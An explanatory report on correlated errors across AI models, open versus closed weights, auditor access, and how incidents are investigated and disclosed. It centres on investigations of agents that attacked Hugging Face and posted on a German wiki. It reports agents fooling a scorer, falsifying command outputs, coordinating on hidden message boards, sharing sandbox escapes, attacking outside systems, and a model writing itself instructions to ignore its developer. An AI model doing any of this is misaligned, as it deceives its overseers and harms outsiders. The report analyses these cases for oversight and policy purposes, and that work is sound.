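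Kim and colleagues measured errors more directly with multiple-choice tests. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. The tests may explain part of this agreement, since a plausible wrong option can mislead any model, and a mistake in the answer key can cause good models to be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

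This limits how much a business gains by asking several models and taking a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine models to judge a set of items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

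Choosing models from different families sounds like a remedy, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, then

share that both accept = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

In one set of measurements of the models' internal activity, r was 0.36 for two models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. If p is 20%, the lower r reduces the share of false claims that both models accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Staying within the same family but cutting p to 15% would reduce that share to 6.8%. A business would therefore gain more from a second model that is moderately more accurate than from one that only comes from a different family. The measured benefit of mixing families was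 even smaller. With one way of reading the models' activity, the shared error fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These results come from 15 open-weight models, so the figures for frontier closed models may differ.

The benefit also depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that choosing among several models' answers cannot help on a question that all of them get wrong. This happened on 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test. For each of 130 questions on a graduate-level science test, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. But the questions were multiple-choice, and if 52 models guessed at random, at least one would nearly always be right. A business would still need a way to tell which model's answer was correct.

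A second supplier helps when a fault comes from one company's update or servers. OpenAI's sycophantic update did not change Claude, and Anthropic's misrouting did not affect ChatGPT, so customers who had already prepared and tested an alternative could have switched. The preparation is necessary because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. A second supplier helps much less with faults that arise from similar training. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all attacked outsiders' systems during tests.

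### The comparison with open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep the same version for as long as they like. They can test it thoroughly, inspect its internal activity and repeat an experiment years later. If an update makes the model sycophantic, they can skip the update or return to the old version without waiting for the developer to agree that there is a problem.

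Many customers give up part of this advantage by paying another company to host an open model. Gao's 11 altered Llama services and the 34 changes to hosted open-weight models show that these customers can also get something other than what they expected. But they can compare the service with the published weights. A closed model's customers can only compare it with its own past replies, so they can't detect a fault that was there from the start.

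Anyone who keeps an old version of a model also keeps its faults. If GPT-4o's weights had been public in April 2025, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but some would not have heard about it and others would have preferred the old version's flattery. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of open models at the time that "you can't roll these things back". The problem is much worse when a model has a dangerous capability, because people determined to misuse it have little reason to replace it and can train away its safeguards.

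The developer of an open-weight model also sees little of how people use it. The developer can't replay a large sample of recent conversations to test the next version, as OpenAI does, or run a monitor on every agent. A hosting company could do this for its own customers, but nobody can do it for copies on private computers. This lack of records matters most for rare failures, because noticing a pattern may require data from millions of users.

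Open weights do not prevent correlated failure either. If thousands of businesses download the same popular model, they share its faults just as they would with a closed one, and those faults may last longer because nobody can correct every copy. The risk comes from how many people depend on one model, and a closed model can also change for all of its users on the same day.

The claim that central control makes unpredictability harder to manage therefore holds for customers and researchers, who can't stop a closed model from changing or establish what changed. It doesn't hold for a serious fault that the developer has recognised and wants to stop, because a developer that runs every copy has by far the best chance of stopping it. But a fault can affect people before the company knows about it or accepts that it is serious. OpenAI heard unease from its testers before the GPT-4o launch, and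 Anthropic received complaints from users for weeks in 2025. In both cases, central control meant that only the company could act, and everyone else had to wait until it was convinced.

Developers could reduce this disadvantage while keeping the ability to withdraw a model. They could announce every change that might affect behaviour, keep dated versions available for longer, and release updates to a small share of users first. Customers who stayed on an old version would miss some improvements, and the developer would still need to be able to override their choice in an emergency. But most updates are not emergencies, and OpenAI's 19 stable services suggest that a developer can keep a model stable when it has promised to.

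## What outsiders can see and what developers disclose

A customer who suspects a fault in a closed model can only send it prompts and study the replies. Outside evaluators and investigators sometimes get more access, and their conclusions depend heavily on what the developer lets them see.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model will miss faults they could find with its weights or with records of how the developer built it. The table lists five kinds of access. They aren't strictly ranked, since an evaluator may see a model's raw chain of thought without having its weights.

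| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That a model can misbehave in a certain way, and how often it does so on chosen prompts | How often this happens in real use |
| Raw chains of thought | Whether the model wrote down a plan to cheat, or doubts that it left out of its answer | Reasoning that the model never put into words |
| Usage logs | How often a known failure affects real users, and what happened in a particular incident | What in training caused it |
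| Weights | How likely very rare failures are, and whether internal activity shows that the model suspects a test | How people use the model |
| Training records | When a behaviour first appeared, and which data or rewards may have encouraged it | How the finished model will act in new situations |

OpenAI's researchers made errors about three times as large in estimating how often a model concealed its uncertainty when graders could not read its chain of thought.

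*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches kinds of evidence to possible causes of an incident. Suppose an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger. Its activity log might show that it had just read a web page containing hidden instructions to do so. Its chain of thought might show that it mistook those instructions for the user's. Documents about the software around the model would show whether anything screened web pages for such text. An investigator who has only the agent's final message can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in a missing filter, and the two need different repairs.

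Public incident databases rarely contain this kind of evidence, because contributions are voluntary and the evidence can be sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep the records and give them to investigators on request.

According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data with automatic classifiers to count similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests ablation, removing part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Ablation would test a suspected cause most directly, but every test requires more training, so outsiders would need the developer's help.

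Some developers already grant much of this access. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence about the risk of agents causing harm inside the companies. Each company had a say in which of that evidence METR could use publicly.

### Reasons for withholding information

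Developers give three main reasons for not sharing more: security, privacy and trade secrets.

The security argument is strongest for weights, which a thief could copy and run without safeguards. It also applies to details of unfixed software flaws. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage. METR could not query it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. These steps made the model safer to store, but they also prevented anyone from rerunning it to find out what would have changed its behaviour.

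Privacy matters most for usage logs, which contain conversations that people expected to stay private. An agent's records can reveal more than a chat because they may include the user's files and browsing history.

Developers withhold much of the rest as trade secrets. Training records could help a competitor copy a method, and raw reasoning text could help it train a rival model. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited METR's public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It gave the same reason for removing details of how it had trained and used the research model.

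Privacy and security are good reasons not to publish logs and weights, but weaker reasons to keep them from a few investigators who work on the developer's premises and under its rules. Claims of trade secrecy are harder to judge, because a detail can be both commercially valuable and embarrassing, and outsiders can't see what the company removed. METR partly addressed this by stating at the front of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers who trust METR therefore don't have to rely on OpenAI alone.

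### METR and Redwood Research's investigation

Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July 2026 AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details of the attack, and that the company had promised a technical report but given no date. On 29 July the three outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed.

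The agreement excluded from the investigation several of the questions that matter most for predicting future behaviour: whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The period under study ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board, in May, and the later attack on OpenAI's own research cluster.

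The investigators got better access as they went on. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, all selected as relevant to the break-in. To check whether these were enough, METR drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

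OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believed it had identified who wrote six more. METR learned only from this larger set that agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands. Its report would have missed this if the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned. Other outside investigators could also trace a sample of messages to the actions that produced them whenever a developer chooses which records to show them.

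METR found that cooperation let the agents do things that a lone agent could not. Some persuaded agents whose budgets were nearly spent to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks, so that the others could learn how to fool the scorer. METR also searched for agents that had tried to alert a human. It found none, though between three and six had considered it. One of them reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials.

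These findings are limited because the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading at 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read one of three million tokens. The reading agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol's accounts tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding label, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

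METR did not catch Sol lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed. Having another company's model repeat part of the analysis would have been a useful check, although models from different developers make many of the same errors.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and the agreement did not cover checking it.

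OpenAI and METR differ most on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary driver was attempts to look up solutions online. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since OpenAI also describes agents trying to work out how the test would grade them. But both accept that most of the agents already had a correct answer, which fits METR's explanation better.

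The difference affects what a developer should do next. If agents are looking for answers, the developer can hide the answers better. If they already have the answers and are trying to get past a check on how they found them, hiding the answers won't help, and a stricter check may give them more reason to falsify their records.

The reports also give different figures for how much of the test was impossible. OpenAI points to the 198 tasks, out of 898, that its models had never solved. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. If the lower figure holds for tasks as well, about 269 were impossible to solve properly:

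0.30 × 898 ≈ 269

At least 71 of these would then be tasks that OpenAI's models had answered correctly at some point. The models could have done so only by unintended routes, which the company's scorer did not check for. On that reading, some of the cheating had already gone undetected in earlier test scores.

OpenAI's and METR's accounts of tampering may both be true, though they appear to conflict. OpenAI has said that the agents did not alter the logs its graders and monitors use, while METR found false outputs in the transcripts themselves. If an agent arranges for a command to return something false, the log can record that output accurately, but the output would still mislead a monitor reading the log.

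OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR doesn't reproduce the prompt in its report either, but says that each agent was clearly told to use one particular vulnerability and warned that it would fail for using any other approach. The agents broke this rule, so vague instructions can't explain the attack.

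METR discloses that it took no payment apart from the computing credits, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It also writes that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR could only ask OpenAI for records, whereas an official air accident investigator can demand them from an airline. The arrangement still produced much more information than OpenAI's report alone would have, including a different explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

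### The wiki incident

Nine days after METR's report, a team led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence on whether there was a broader pattern, a question METR had agreed not to examine. The team had found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service.

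The agents had been working on timed tasks that required looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to share answers, sources and ways of escaping their sandboxes. Some tried to work out the random seeds behind the questions so they could predict what would come next.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | An agent first succeeds in writing to the wiki |
| June | A moderator notices the posts and starts deleting them; backup pages appear |
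| 21 June | Someone browses the wiki from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco |
| 22 June | The editing stops |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident and says it did not disclose it publicly |

The events of 21 and 22 June strongly suggest that someone at OpenAI found the posts and stopped them. If so, the company knew about them for 76 days before it said anything publicly.

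According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI says it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and written about it in publications such as system cards. It handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed its role a day after discovering it. It saw the wiki posts as another example of behaviour it had already documented. OpenAI now says that misalignment has begun to cause new types of real-world impact, and that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting such cases.

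This way of sorting incidents made sense while misaligned behaviour stayed inside experiments, but it was a poor fit for the wiki incident, in which a volunteer had to clean up thousands of posts. It also hid a useful warning. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the July attack had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. With a public account of the wiki incident in late June, other developers would have known to look for the same behaviour. The account might also have helped inside OpenAI, where the leaders who dealt with an outage two weeks later did not understand the significance of agents communicating.

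The researchers succeeded because a wiki keeps a public history of every edit, and they found roughly 1,000 more posts on other public sites. But the main message board in the July attack was on a service inside OpenAI's network, where outsiders could not have searched for it, so the researchers' success does not show that outsiders can usually find what a developer leaves out.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

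According to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), the framework that OpenAI promised after the wiki incident and published on 16 September covers unauthorised actions, coordination between models and evasion of oversight. A case can qualify without involving harm or a security breach. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how significant an incident is.

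Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, explain the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure.** OpenAI aims to publish a report within six business days.
- **Minor investigation.** It aims to publish within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation.** This track is generally for complex cases involving third parties and takes longer.

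OpenAI may issue an early notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Responsible disclosure means giving the owner of vulnerable software time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. An employee who thinks the company is wrong to withhold a case can take it to senior leadership.

In the first six reports, OpenAI describes what a model did and in what setting, such as training or evaluation, and sometimes gives a count or a short quotation from the model. In one, it reports finding 27 cases in which an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore its developer. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it searched, so readers can't calculate a rate or tell whether the behaviour is common or becoming more common. Ezell and colleagues would also want investigators to have the activity logs, the system's documentation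 and details of its tools.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told ABC News that the process was a step in the right direction but "remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI decides whether a case qualifies, which track it belongs on and whether some other obligation justifies a delay. An employee who objects can appeal only to other people at OpenAI. The company has said it wants more objective criteria and hopes to develop them with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

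The wiki incident would clearly qualify under the framework, since the agents coordinated without authorisation. But because it involved third parties, it could have gone on the slowest track, which has no fixed target date. The short deadlines apply mostly to cases that stayed inside the company, so outsiders affected by an incident could wait longest for an explanation. OpenAI could improve this by setting a deadline for the early notice and leaving only the full report open-ended.

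The framework has still made public information that nobody outside OpenAI had. The oldest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, so OpenAI took about 11 months to report it. Under the new targets, OpenAI would report a similar case within days or weeks of someone recognising it, but the targets don't help with incidents that no employee notices.

### Legal duties and the White House accord

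Governments have begun to require reports too, but mostly of harm. Ezell and colleagues use the OECD's distinction between AI incidents and AI hazards. An incident is an event that leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights, and a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Surprising behaviour that hurt nobody is therefore a hazard only if it could plausibly lead to an incident, and a habit like mentioning goblins is neither.

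The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 limits these to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of between two and 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

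Neither the Act nor the code requires a separate report of surprising behaviour that did no harm. The Act also generally exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. That leaves some doubt about whether the Act applies to incidents like the July attack, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a little more. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm:

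- injury or death resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their theft or alteration;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- injury or death caused by loss of control of a model.

The remaining kind does not. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that falsified its own records to hide an escape might qualify. Calculator hacking would not, and the wiki posts probably wouldn't either, since the agents wrote them openly on a public site.

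SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic has said that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer. The reports go to the state, and the public will see only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

The White House accord, which President Trump and AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Hiring an auditor does not in itself oblige a company to report anything, so whether the accord covers unexpected behaviour that causes no harm will depend on what the auditors may examine and whom they must tell. An auditor with access to monitoring records and staff could learn of a message board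 while it was still only a hazard. At that stage, the EU's rules would not require a report, and California's usually would not either.
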